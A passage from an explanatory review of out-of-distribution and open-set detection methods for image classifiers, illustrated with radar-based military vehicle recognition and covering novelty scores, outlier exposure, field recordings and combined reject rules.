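novelty score = exp(a r) / (exp(a r) + Σ_j exp(s_j)).

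The constant a scales the residual so that the extra score has the same average over the training images as the largest ordinary score. If the average largest score is 2 and the average residual is 1, then a = 2. An image with ordinary scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 then has a novelty score of 0.40 if its residual is 1, and 0.83 if its residual is 2. The system works with an existing network and stores the main directions and the constant.

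ViM misses an unseen type that differs from known types only along the main directions. For example, a vehicle twice as long and twice as wide as any known one lies on the line and has no residual, but the Mahalanobis distance would detect it. ViM did much better than confidence on the unseen aircraft that Chen and colleagues tested, but Li and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat confidence or the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. Adding confidence and the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on other unseen images.

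*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) uses "residual" differently, to mean the difference between the feature lists of two images. Lee and Kim compute these differences for pairs of the same type and pairs of different types, then examine their distribution. Radar images of similar scenes contain similar echoes from the ground and vegetation. Subtraction cancels much of this shared background, but not random noise, which differs from image to image. It also discards what each feature meant, which Lee and Kim consider acceptable because a novelty test only has to return "known" or "unknown".

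A residual is the error left after rebuilding a feature list from its main directions. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list, extends this idea to whole images. The novelty score is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Because the network is trained only on known types, it should reconstruct a new one badly. *C2AE Class Conditioned Auto Encoder for Open Set Recognition* (2019) makes the reconstruction depend on the proposed class, so the system can check whether the image fits that class before labelling it.

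Reconstruction error can fail to reveal an unseen vehicle, because a flexible autoencoder may learn to draw general features, such as edges and bright spots, and reconstruct the vehicle quite well. The error also depends on image noise. The autoencoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which cannot reproduce the random grain, or speckle, of a radar image, so a noisy image of a known tank may have a larger error than a clean image of an unseen one.

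### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), how often inputs like x occur in known data. This seems the most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs such as x = 8, which is improbable for both tanks and trucks, but several groups found that it can fail with images. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) showed that deep density models can rate images from a different dataset as more likely than images like those in their training data.

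Part of the explanation is that, with many features, the inputs with the highest density are not typical. For 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where every feature is exactly average. It is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher there than at a typical training example, which deviates a little on most features. An unnaturally average input, such as a blurred or nearly blank image, can therefore have a higher density than any image of a real vehicle.

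Li and colleagues give a deeper reason, which is that the ideal score is the density of unseen data divided by the density of known data, and p(x) supplies only the denominator. In their example, known data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unseen data follow the same curve centered on 2. A model with the correct curve for known data flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the known data far to the left flags only high values and gets 92.1%. Density also depends on the units, so converting radar brightness to decibels changes which images have the lowest density, even though the vehicles in them are the same.

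Their experiments show the same conflict on real images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. As they gradually replaced the measured covariances with a spherical one, the model described known images worse but detected unseen ones better. The spherical version amounts to straight-line distance from the class averages, so that distance is worth trying too. Among models trained directly on photographs of faces, those that assigned the faces higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, failed badly.

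### Disagreement between networks

Disagreement among several networks can also serve as a novelty score, but it requires several sets of weights and several runs per image. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement fades as the amount of known data grows. They trained the last layer of a network on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of weights consistent with the data. With more training images, that range narrowed and the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a single network. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about which known label is right, which more images of known types can resolve.

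Zhao and colleagues add random noise to the weights of one network several times, average the outputs, and measure how far the average has moved from the original output. In their data from industrial control systems, the average moved further for known inputs than for unseen ones. They attribute this to erratic changes for unseen inputs, which cancel out. The system therefore flags low values as novel, whereas with ordinary disagreement it flags high ones, so the direction is easy to get wrong.

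### Reciprocal points

The scores so far describe where known types lie. Reciprocal point learning also trains the network to keep some space free for unseen ones. Each known type gets a reciprocal point, which stands for everything that is *not* that type, and the network learns to push images of the type away from it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, applied this to radar. For an image with features z and a reciprocal point P_k, their distance is

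D_k = |z − P_k|² / m − z · P_k,

where m is the number of features. A softmax over these distances gives the type probabilities, so the type whose reciprocal point is *furthest* from the image wins. If nothing else constrained training, it could push the known types outwards forever. A penalty therefore applies whenever the first term, for an image's own type, exceeds a limit R, which the network learns along with the points. In use, the system rejects an image if the distance for the winning type is below R.

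Known types should end up around the edge of the feature space and unseen types near the middle. If the truck's reciprocal point is at −1 on the toy feature and the tank's is at 1, the distance for "truck" is 11 at the truck average, 2 for the ambiguous object at x = 0.3 and 89 for the unseen vehicle at x = 8. A low distance therefore flags the ambiguous object but misses the unseen vehicle, which scores as more truck-like than any real truck. A trained network may place such a vehicle elsewhere, but the penalty constrains only the training images. The method suits unseen types that lack the features of known ones, but a low distance can mean either ambiguity or novelty.

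Xiao and colleagues also changed the features. They used a standard model that predicts the echo of each scattering centre on a vehicle from the centre's length and direction. They calculated echo patterns for many combinations of the two and set them as starting values for the network's first layer, with 100 to 961 patterns depending on pattern size. This raised accuracy on known types from 53% to 63% with the smallest training set, but by less than one percentage point with the largest. The full system did better than OpenMax and maximum logit in a test on three held-back vehicle types.

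### Features that training throws away

Every score computed from a classifier's features depends on what information the network kept in them. Suppose the sensor also measures vehicle height, which does not differ between tanks and trucks. A new launcher matches the average truck at x = 2 but is six standard deviations taller. Height does not help separate tanks from trucks, so a network trained for that task may give it no weight. In that case, the launcher has the same features as an average truck, so its distance, energy and residual are also the same, and no formula applied to those features can recover its height.

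Li and colleagues base their critique on the argument that a classifier's features can show whether an image produces unusual features, and its scores can show whether the choice among known labels is uncertain, but neither can show whether the object is of a new type. To measure the problem on ImageNet, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate known from unseen classes, using features and correct answers for images from both. A real detector would not have those answers for unseen classes. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate the known classes from a difficult set of unseen ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

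A second experiment tested whether the features lacked the necessary information or the score didn't use it. The researchers again used unseen images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, then measured the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. The AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a newer network design, this removed nearly all of the gap between the distance score and the linear classifier. So the features often did contain the difference between familiar and unseen images, but the full distance score also included directions that didn't matter, like the 99 extra features in the toy example.

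The useful directions also changed with the unseen data. Directions chosen to detect one set of unseen classes made the score worse at detecting textures and another set of natural images. A builder who tunes a score on farm vehicles may therefore make it worse at detecting new launchers. Methods such as ViM try to find good directions from known images alone, but with the transformers they did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on the difficult set.

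The scores can still be useful despite this critique. A distance rule catches x = 8 whenever the features preserve x, and many unseen vehicles will differ from the known ones in something the network had to learn anyway. Some training methods also help preserve information, such as limiting how much the network distorts distances, as in the digit experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues. But a good result on one unseen type is weak evidence that a score will detect another type that differs in some other way.

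### What pretrained models change

A network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images is likely to keep many more features than one trained on ten vehicle types. Li and colleagues compared 54 models from nine design families and found that larger models and more pretraining data generally improve detection, though slowly on difficult cases. With the largest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet images, the linear classifier's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the linear classifier at every size.

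Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as "unseen". Internet photographs used for pretraining probably include most vehicles in public service, even those missing from the recogniser's label list. This helps in the field, since the model may already have features that distinguish these vehicles. But a test on them may overstate the system's performance if the concern is a weapon that nobody has photographed.

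Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text and can score an image against any written label. The builder can add "combine harvester" to the list of labels without collecting any images of one, which suits what Geng and colleagues call unknown knowns. However, the list will omit any type that nobody thought to add, so the system still needs a novelty score.

Radar benefits less directly. Lee and Kim warn that methods proven on photographs may not work on radar images, which have lower resolution and more noise. For someone building a radar system, Inkawhich's network, which was pretrained on unlabelled radar images, is a more relevant example than a network trained on internet pictures.

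### Matching the score to the problem

For an existing network, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are sensible first choices because they are easy to try and directly measure closeness to known data. If they fail on a held-back type, the linear classifier of Li and colleagues can help diagnose why. If it can separate that type from the known ones, the features contain the difference, and another distance or fewer feature directions may help. If it can't, the builder probably needs different training, a pretrained network or another sensor.

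The threshold should be set on known images, for example at the value that accepts 99% of a held-out set. Lee and Kim point out that a threshold tuned on a few unseen types becomes less accurate as others appear, and that nobody can retune it for each new type on a battlefield. Setting it on known images fixes the share of known targets that are wrongly rejected, as long as conditions stay the same, but the false acceptance rate will still vary with the unseen type.

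| Score | What the system must store | Use it when | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded SVM, such as W-SVM | Training examples that define each boundary, and the fitted curves | There are few features and few types | Many features; thresholds that depend on the number of unseen types |
| OpenMax | One list of average scores and three curve settings per type | The network is fixed and has many types | Close relatives of known types; settings tuned on sample unseen images |
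| Mahalanobis distance | Type averages and one covariance matrix | Each type forms one compact cloud | Many irrelevant features |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of all reference images | Types have several distinct appearances | Mislabelled examples; known types in new conditions |
| Maximum logit or energy | A threshold | Storage and computing time are very limited | Unseen types that produce high scores |
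| ViM | Main directions of the features and one constant | Known features fill only some directions | Unseen types that differ along those same directions |
| Reconstruction error | A second network | Images are clean and known types look alike | Noise; new objects that are easy to reconstruct |
| Density model | A generative network | There are few features and their distribution is well understood | Foreign images that get a higher density than known ones |
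| Disagreement between networks | Several networks | Training data are scarce | Fades as known data grow |
| Reciprocal points | One point per type and a limit | The builder can retrain the network | Unseen types with stronger features than known ones |

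## Training with stand-ins for unseen types

Training a network only on tanks and trucks doesn't teach it to use height, so it can miss the tall launcher. Height becomes useful if the builder also trains the network to reject images of tall farm vehicles. The farm vehicles are stand-ins, examples from outside the label list that represent types the system may meet later. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, give a similar reason for using stand-ins. They say that a suitable feature space is hard to find, so a builder often has to learn one, and examples from outside the known types help. They compared ways of obtaining such examples for overhead and radar imagery. A builder can use real vehicles, unrelated images, artificial examples or unlabelled recordings from the field.

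### Confuser vehicles

Radar recognition systems commonly store models of the targets only and declare a target whenever an image matches one closely enough. Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, added models of confusers, vehicles outside the target list, and compared each image with every model. They also modelled how match scores vary for targets and for confusers, which helps turn the scores into a probability. On the MSTAR radar images, confuser models raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94.

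The harder test used confusers that had no model in the library. With the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, the two additions together raised the share of targets detected from 40% to 65%. With detection fixed at 90%, they cut the false alarm rate from 50% to 35%, so about a third of these confusers were still mistaken for targets.

Suppose the library in the toy example includes a confuser model at x = 8. A new vehicle at x = 6 is four standard deviations from the average truck but only two from the confuser, so the system rejects it. A new vehicle at x = −8 is closest to the tank model and gets the label "tank". Confuser models help with a new type only if that type resembles a confuser more than it resembles a target.

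Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, needed no confusers because they used the known types as stand-ins for one another. Beside the ordinary classifier, their network has a yes-or-no classifier for each known type, which learns from that type as the positive examples and from the other known types as the negative ones. Because the negatives far outnumber the positives, each training image updates only two of these classifiers:

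loss = −log b_y − log(1 − b_n).

Here b_y is the probability of "yes" from the classifier for the image's own type, and b_n is the highest probability of "yes" from any other type's classifier. In use, the ordinary classifier proposes a type, and the system rejects the image if that type's yes-or-no classifier gives a probability of "yes" below 0.9.

The yes-or-no probabilities don't have to sum to one, so an unfamiliar vehicle can get a low probability from every classifier, but nothing in the training requires this. Trained only on tanks and trucks, the truck classifier would learn the same log-odds of 4x as before and accept the unfamiliar vehicle at x = 8.

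Safaei and colleagues tested the method on visible and thermal images of eight vehicles, with five known and three unseen in each trial. At a range of 1,000 metres, the AUROC on visible images was 98.6%, compared with 96.1% for plain confidence. When they combined images from three ranges, the gain shrank to 0.2 percentage points on visible images and 0.9 on thermal ones, less than the variation between trials. Accuracy over six outputs (the five types and "unknown") rose more, from 81% to 86% on visible images and from 78% to 86% on thermal ones, but this measure also depends on each method's threshold.

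### Outlier exposure and the "other" class

Real confusers are expensive to image, whereas unrelated pictures are nearly free. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about large collections of such pictures. For K known types, training minimises

average of [−log p_y(x)] over known images + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x)] over stand-ins.

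The first term is the ordinary training objective, which rewards a high probability for the true type y. The second is smallest when the model gives every type the same probability, 1/K, for a stand-in. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. In use, the system rejects images it classifies with low confidence, as before.

The alternative is to add an "other" class, which gives the network K + 1 outputs, and to minimise

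average of [−log p_y(x)] over known images + λ × average of [−log p_other(x)] over stand-ins.

Both objectives have a simple solution if the network is flexible enough to reach it. Let f(x) be the density of known inputs at x, q(x) the density of stand-ins, and P(k | x) the true probability of type *k* among known inputs. Then outlier exposure gives

p_k(x) = [f(x) P(k | x) + λ q(x) / K] / [f(x) + λ q(x)],

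and the added class gives

p_other(x) = λ q(x) / [f(x) + λ q(x)].

Suppose the stand-ins in the toy example have a mean of x = 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Outlier exposure then lowers the confidence at x = 8 from almost 1 to 0.5, the same as for an ambiguous input at x = 0. With an "other" class, the classifier splits the probability at x = 0 equally between "tank" and "truck" but labels the vehicle at x = 8 "other", which keeps the two reasons for withholding a label separate.

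Neither method has any effect at x = −8, where there are no stand-ins, and the classifier still labels a new vehicle there a tank with a confidence of almost 1. Stand-ins spread evenly from −20 to 20 would cover both sides, but some would fall among the known vehicles. Under outlier exposure, the confidence for an average truck would then drop from 0.9997 to 0.97, and a threshold of 0.95 would reject about a third of known vehicles instead of 10%. A builder who has set a threshold by Chow's rule must therefore set it again after this kind of training.

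Hendrycks and colleagues tested on types of image that were absent from the stand-ins. Training with stand-ins raised the AUROC of confidence from 89.3% to 97.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The stand-ins did not have to resemble the unseen images, since exposure to ordinary photographs helped a network trained on house numbers to detect emojis. The variety of stand-ins mattered more than their quantity. Increasing the number of stand-in classes from 10 to 30 clearly improved detection for the CIFAR-10 network, but adding more classes from the same collection helped very little.

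They found that an added reject class performed less well than outlier exposure. By contrast, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares methods on images of plant diseases, treats the added class as a rough upper bound on achievable performance, provided that the builder knows the outliers and can label them in advance. The builder can do this for civilian vehicles that can be listed, but still needs a novelty score for other unseen types.

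More recent results are less encouraging when the stand-ins come from the same image collection as the known types. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known types and 800 others as stand-ins. Outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 85.8%, but 69% of images of unseen types were accepted as known at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of images of known types. The paper's own method reduced this to 64%, but its AUROC was lower, at 80.8%.

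### Artificial examples

Generative networks can produce stand-ins when no suitable images exist. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a generator that makes images near the boundaries between known classes. Training on its images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to only 89.6%, while training on real photographs raised it to 97.2%. Generators have improved since, and on specialised images they can now work better than photographs. *RODEO* (2025) compared random noise, a fixed set of ImageNet photographs and images generated to suit each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for some of its datasets.

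| Known images | Noise | ImageNet photographs | Generated for the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.4% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 61.8% | 87.3% |
| Tumour scans | 51.7% | 71.8% | 89.0% |
| Manufactured parts | 41.9% | 64.6% | 61.5% |

With ImageNet photographs as stand-ins, the AUROC was much lower on medical scans and manufactured parts than on CIFAR-10. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) likewise found random natural images uninformative for detecting subtle manufacturing defects. Radar images differ from photographs at least as much as medical scans do, so training with photographs as stand-ins may do little to help a radar network detect unfamiliar vehicles.

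It is also possible to skip the image and make artificial feature lists. The simplest way is to mix two known types:

z_new = m z_a + (1 − m) z_b,

where z_a and z_b are the features of images of two different types and m is a number between 0 and 1. In 2025, researchers applied this to MSTAR with nine known types and one, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, held back. They first trained the network to pull each known type into a compact cluster, so that the mixtures would fall in the gaps. They labelled the mixtures as a tenth class and trained on them, while a second network with shared weights kept practising on the nine known types.

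Mixing alone identified 45% of the images of the unseen gun as unknown. Adding compact clusters raised this to 77% but caused more errors on known vehicles. An ordinary nine-type classifier got every image of the gun wrong but had an accuracy of 87.5% over all ten types. Mixing alone lowered this to 86.5%, adding compact clusters raised it to 87.7%, and adding the second network raised it to 90.3%. Most of the final gain came from preventing errors on the known types.

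Mixtures always lie between the types they come from. In the toy example, they would fall between −2 and 2, where ambiguous tanks and trucks also lie, so they would teach the network nothing about x = 8. With hundreds of features, the space between two clusters is often empty, and a new vehicle that combines a familiar hull with a familiar turret might fall there, but a vehicle with a feature that no known type has would not. Other methods sample from the sparse edges of the known clusters, but *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that producing varied and representative artificial outliers remains a key challenge.

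### Learning the stand-ins and little else

Hendrycks and colleagues also made stand-ins by adding noise to known images, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. The training objective rewards the network for using any difference between the two sets of images, including the camera, the site or the processing. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how networks trained on real outliers also overfit to differences between the datasets and may then fail on other unseen types.

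In radar images, the ground around the vehicle can be an easy shortcut of this kind. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an experiment on MSTAR in which removing the background cut a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while hiding the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. If the builder images all the targets at one site and all the confusers at another, the network can reject every confuser by its background, and it will then accept a new launcher parked where the targets were imaged.

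The clearest sign of this failure is a higher AUROC on fresh images of the stand-in types than on types from another source that were not used in training. If the AUROC is 99% on the stand-ins and 70% on the other types, the network has mostly learned to recognize the stand-ins. A second check is to image known vehicles at the confuser site. If the system rejects them there but accepts them at their original site, it is probably responding to the site. The cheapest way to prevent this is to image targets and confusers at the same places, on the same passes.

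Training with stand-ins can also lower accuracy on known types. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in altered conditions. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images may also be unsure about a familiar tank in snow. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not capture the fine distinctions between known types and similar unseen ones. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods for spotting unexpected obstacles, found little research on how the choice of stand-ins affects the result.

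### What known types alone cannot teach

No choice of stand-ins can protect against every unseen type, and a mathematical result explains why. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) considered methods that learn only from known types. They call the problem learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best recogniser in its class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of known and unseen distributions. They proved that no method can do this when every pair is permitted, unless the recognisers in the class all separate known from unseen in the same way.

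In the toy example, suppose the system must accept 95% of known vehicles. If unseen vehicles average x = 4, the best rule rejects everything above 3.28 and accepts 24% of the unseen vehicles. If they average −4 instead, the same rule accepts nearly all of them. A cautious rule that rejects both very high and very low values accepts 36% of unseen vehicles in either case. The known tanks and trucks are identical in both cases, so more images of them can't be used to determine which rule is best.

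The known and unseen curves overlap in that example, but Fang and colleagues proved that learning remains impossible even without overlap if three conditions hold. The class of recognisers has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), it includes a recogniser that rejects any given input, and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a recogniser can accept. Ordinary neural networks on continuous measurements generally meet these conditions. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved a similar result in *SCOD* for systems that must also accept a minimum share of known inputs and avoid mislabelling them.

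These theorems rule out a method with a guarantee for every possible distribution of unseen types. A method can still work well on particular unseen types, and guarantees are possible under extra assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that suitable methods can learn to detect unseen types that always keep some minimum distance from known ones. These include a nearest-neighbour test when the range of inputs is bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is also learnable when known and unseen data don't overlap and the density of either can't change too sharply. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have such helpful properties. A builder can't verify such a property for a weapon that nobody has seen, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether methods can learn to detect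 unseen types close to known ones.

The limit still applies when the set of stand-ins is fixed. The same farm vehicles would be in the training set whether the unseen types averaged 4 or −4, so they carry no information about which average is correct. They reflect an assumption about what unseen types look like, which may be a good one. To learn the correct average, the builder needs data that the unseen types have influenced.

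### Recordings from the field

A fielded sensor collects such data anyway. Its recordings mix known and unseen vehicles, and nobody has to label them. Franc and colleagues use them in a method called POSCOD:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled images of known types.
2. Record unlabelled images in use.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the training images from the recordings.
4. Convert its output into a novelty score.

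The second classifier can't separate known vehicles well, because they occur in both sets, but unseen vehicles occur only in the recordings. If the two sets are the same size and a share π of the recordings shows unseen types, the odds that an image x came from the recordings are

odds(x) = (1 − π) + π g(x).

Here g(x), the ideal novelty score, is how often x occurs among unseen types divided by how often it occurs among known types. Suppose 10% of the recordings show unseen vehicles, with an average x of 8. The odds are then 0.9 for an average truck and about 13 million at x = 8. The builder can subtract the lowest odds from 1 to get the unseen share, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and then solve the equation for g(x).

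An ordinary two-way classifier lets the odds fall to zero, which would be right only if the recordings contained no known vehicles. POSCOD therefore adds a constant, a, to the usual formula:

P(training set | x) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(w · z + b)),

where z is the list of features and training sets a, w and b. With sets of equal size, a is an estimate of 1 − π. The final system combines the novelty score with the first classifier's expected error in one rule.

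Franc and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with five sets of unseen images. They averaged the error rate on accepted known images with the false acceptance rate, then averaged the result over all levels of coverage. POSCOD scored between 4.2% and 7.4%, while the best rival on each set scored between 6.8% and 17.0%. POSCOD did about as well as a version trained on unseen images already separated from the known ones, so labelling the recordings would have helped little.

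POSCOD had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on up to half of each unseen set and tested on the rest. The results therefore show how well it detects types that had already turned up in the recordings. The training does not cover a launcher that first appears afterwards, so the builder has to keep recording and retraining.

*HOpenCls* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses unlabelled recordings, in this case images that measure many wavelengths of light. It trains one detector per known class to separate that class from the recordings, and reduces the influence of known objects in them. For radar, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021) starts with a recogniser trained by outlier exposure and updates it with samples collected where it was deployed. A few samples were enough to improve detection.

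Learning from recordings also requires the known vehicles to look the same in the recordings as in the training set, and to occur in the same proportions. Suppose the toy recogniser trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks, but the recordings are 90% trucks and 10% tanks, with no unseen types. The odds are then 1.8 for a typical truck and 0.2 for a typical tank. POSCOD would set 1 − π to 0.2 and estimate that 80% of the recordings show unseen types, all of which look like trucks. An analyst who identified the vehicles in even 50 of the recordings would discover the mistake.

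## Combining the two tests in one decision rule

A calibrated classifier estimates the chance that a label is wrong, and field recordings can supply an estimate of g(x), the density ratio of unseen to known inputs. The recogniser has to turn these two numbers into one decision. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, showed that when both numbers are known exactly, the best decision depends on a weighted sum of the two.

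### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a share p of all inputs shows unseen types. A correct label costs nothing and a wrong label on a known type costs 1, as before. Rejecting a known type costs e1, labelling an unseen type costs e2, and rejecting an unseen type costs e3. Let f(x) be the density of known inputs at x, u(x) the density of unseen ones, and r(x) the chance that the best label is wrong if the type is known. The two possible actions at x then add these amounts to the average loss:

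labelling: (1 − p) f(x) r(x) + p u(x) e2

rejecting: (1 − p) f(x) e1 + p u(x) e3.

The decision at one value of x has no effect on the loss at another, so the best rule takes the cheaper action at each. Subtracting the last term of the second line from both and dividing by (1 − p) f(x) gives

reject if r(x) + (e2 − e3) × p/(1 − p) × g(x) > e1,

since g(x) = u(x)/f(x). If p is zero, this is Chow's rule with e1 as the cost of a rejection. The classifier itself doesn't change, because every label on an unseen object costs the same e2 and the most probable known type is still the best choice. That is a simplification, since calling a new launcher a tractor may be worse than calling it a tank.

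### The three objects again

Suppose e1 = 0.05, e2 = 5, e3 = 0 and p = 2%. The value of e2 makes labelling an unseen vehicle as bad as mislabelling five known ones. Suppose unseen vehicles are spread evenly from −10 to 10, so their density there is 0.05. The weight on g is 5 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.102.

| Object | r(x) | g(x) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.31 | Reject |
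| x = 2.1 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.026 | Label "truck" |
| x = 8 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 16 million | 1.7 million | Reject |

The rule handles the ambiguous object and the unseen vehicle correctly, but it labels the decoy at x = 2.1 a truck because the two terms indicate neither ambiguity nor novelty.

The result depends heavily on p, which the builder seldom knows. With the other settings unchanged, the rule gives these results in the toy example:

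| Share of unseen inputs | Distance from zero at which the rule gives a label | Coverage | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.74 | 90% | 93% |
| 0.2% | 0.77 to 4.45 | 89% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.89 to 3.66 | 82% | 28% |
| 2% | 1.10 to 3.16 | 69% | 21% |
| 3% | 1.40 to 2.71 | 49% | 13% |
| 4% | None | 0% | 0% |

The rule labels nothing when more than about 3.8% of inputs are unseen vehicles. The most familiar inputs are those near an average tank or truck, where the known density is 0.20 and the unseen density is 0.05, so g is 0.25. At 3.8%, there is about one unseen vehicle for every 25 known ones overall, and one for every 100 near x = 2. Labelling every input near x = 2 would cost 5 for each unseen vehicle, or 0.05 per known one, which equals the cost of a rejection. For less familiar inputs, labelling has a higher expected cost than rejection.

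A system that labels nothing is useless, so a builder who gets this result should check the calculation's inputs. Raising the penalty for a rejection to 0.2 moves the limit to about 14%. Better measurements help more. If a second feature, such as height, follows a standard bell curve among known vehicles and spreads evenly from −10 to 10 among unseen ones, the limit rises to about 24%. But the limit also moves when only an assumption changes. Assuming that unseen vehicles spread from −50 to 50 on the original feature raises it to about 17%, because fewer of them then fall near the known types.

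### Why neither score is enough

The chance of error, r, is lower for the unseen vehicle at x = 8 than for the average truck. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) independently derives the same kind of rule and shows how a type missing from the classifier's labels can raise its confidence. Suppose an image has a 9% chance of showing a tank, 1% a truck and 90% a launcher. A classifier with only tank and truck labels rescales the first two probabilities to 90% and 10%, so it reports "tank" with a confidence of 0.9. The paper also constructs cases in which every known type is equally probable at every input, so confidence is constant and no threshold on it can separate one input from another.

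The density ratio, g, has the opposite weakness. In the toy example, known vehicles are equally rare at x = 0.3 and x = 3.54, so g is 0.82 at both points and a threshold on g treats them alike. But the first could easily be a tank, and the second is almost certainly a truck if it is a known type. With 0.2% unseen inputs, the combined scores are 0.24 and 0.008, so the rule rejects the first and labels the second.

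At that share, the combined rule has a loss of 12 per 1,000 inputs, compared with 17 for Chow's rule and 16 for the best possible threshold on g. At 2% unseen inputs, the combined rule and the best threshold on g both have a loss of about 37, because the risk of unseen types is then enough on its own to justify rejecting the sparse region between tanks and trucks. Chow's rule has a loss of 101, about twice the loss of 49 from rejecting everything.

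Franc and colleagues give an example with a larger difference, in which three known types overlap and the unseen type sits on top of one of them. The system must accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unseen ones. No threshold on r can meet both limits, but a threshold on g meets them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted known inputs. The best weighted sum lowers the error rate to 13.3%.

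They also proved that the weighted sum is the best form of rule for specifications like this one, which set limits on coverage and false acceptance instead of assigning costs. The limits determine the weight and the threshold. This version suits a military buyer better because it doesn't require a value for p, although a buyer who instead limits the share of accepted inputs that are unseen does need to know p.

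The gains on real photographs were small. Franc and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour distance to the confidence score of a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs from other classes as the unseen inputs. The combined score gave an error rate of 0.65% on accepted known images, against 0.68% for confidence alone and 0.67% for distance alone. With a well-tuned weight, the sum could hardly have done worse than either score alone, because it includes each as a special case.

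### Two separate thresholds

The simplest practical rule rejects an input if its confidence is too low or its novelty score is too high. Each threshold has a clear meaning, and the builder can set both using only known images.

In the toy example, a system with Chow's threshold of 0.95 and a distance limit of three standard deviations labels every input between 0.74 and 5 on either side of the midpoint. When 0.2% of inputs are unseen vehicles, its loss is 12.4 per 1,000, almost the same as the best rule's. When 2% are, its loss is 51, slightly worse than rejecting everything, because the distance limit was set without regard to how common unseen vehicles are.

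Separate thresholds also accept inputs that narrowly pass both tests. If the chance of error and the weighted novelty term are both 0.04, each is below a threshold of 0.05, but the expected loss from labeling the input is their sum, 0.08, so the system should reject it. Careful tuning can remove this problem when there is only one feature, but with many features an input can combine any level of ambiguity with any level of novelty, so two fixed thresholds can only approximate the best boundary.

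### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed a different combination, called SIRC, before the optimal rule was known. It starts from confidence and multiplies the remaining doubt by a factor that grows as the input becomes less familiar:

reject if (1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−b(h − a))) > t.

Here h is a score that is higher for familiar inputs, such as the ViM residual with its sign reversed. The builder sets a to three standard deviations below the average h of known images, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. The factor is then about 1.05 for an average known image, 2 for an image three standard deviations below the average, and 21 for an image six below. For ordinary images, the rule is therefore almost the same as a confidence threshold.

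They tested it on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which mislabelled 19% of its test images. The table shows the share of each group accepted by a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly labelled known images. Lower is better in every column.

| Score | Mislabelled known images | Unseen images, average of nine sets | Unseen classes similar to known ones | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
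| Confidence | 52% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% | 80% | 0.3% |
| SIRC, using entropy and the residual | 54% | 30% | 59% | 5% |

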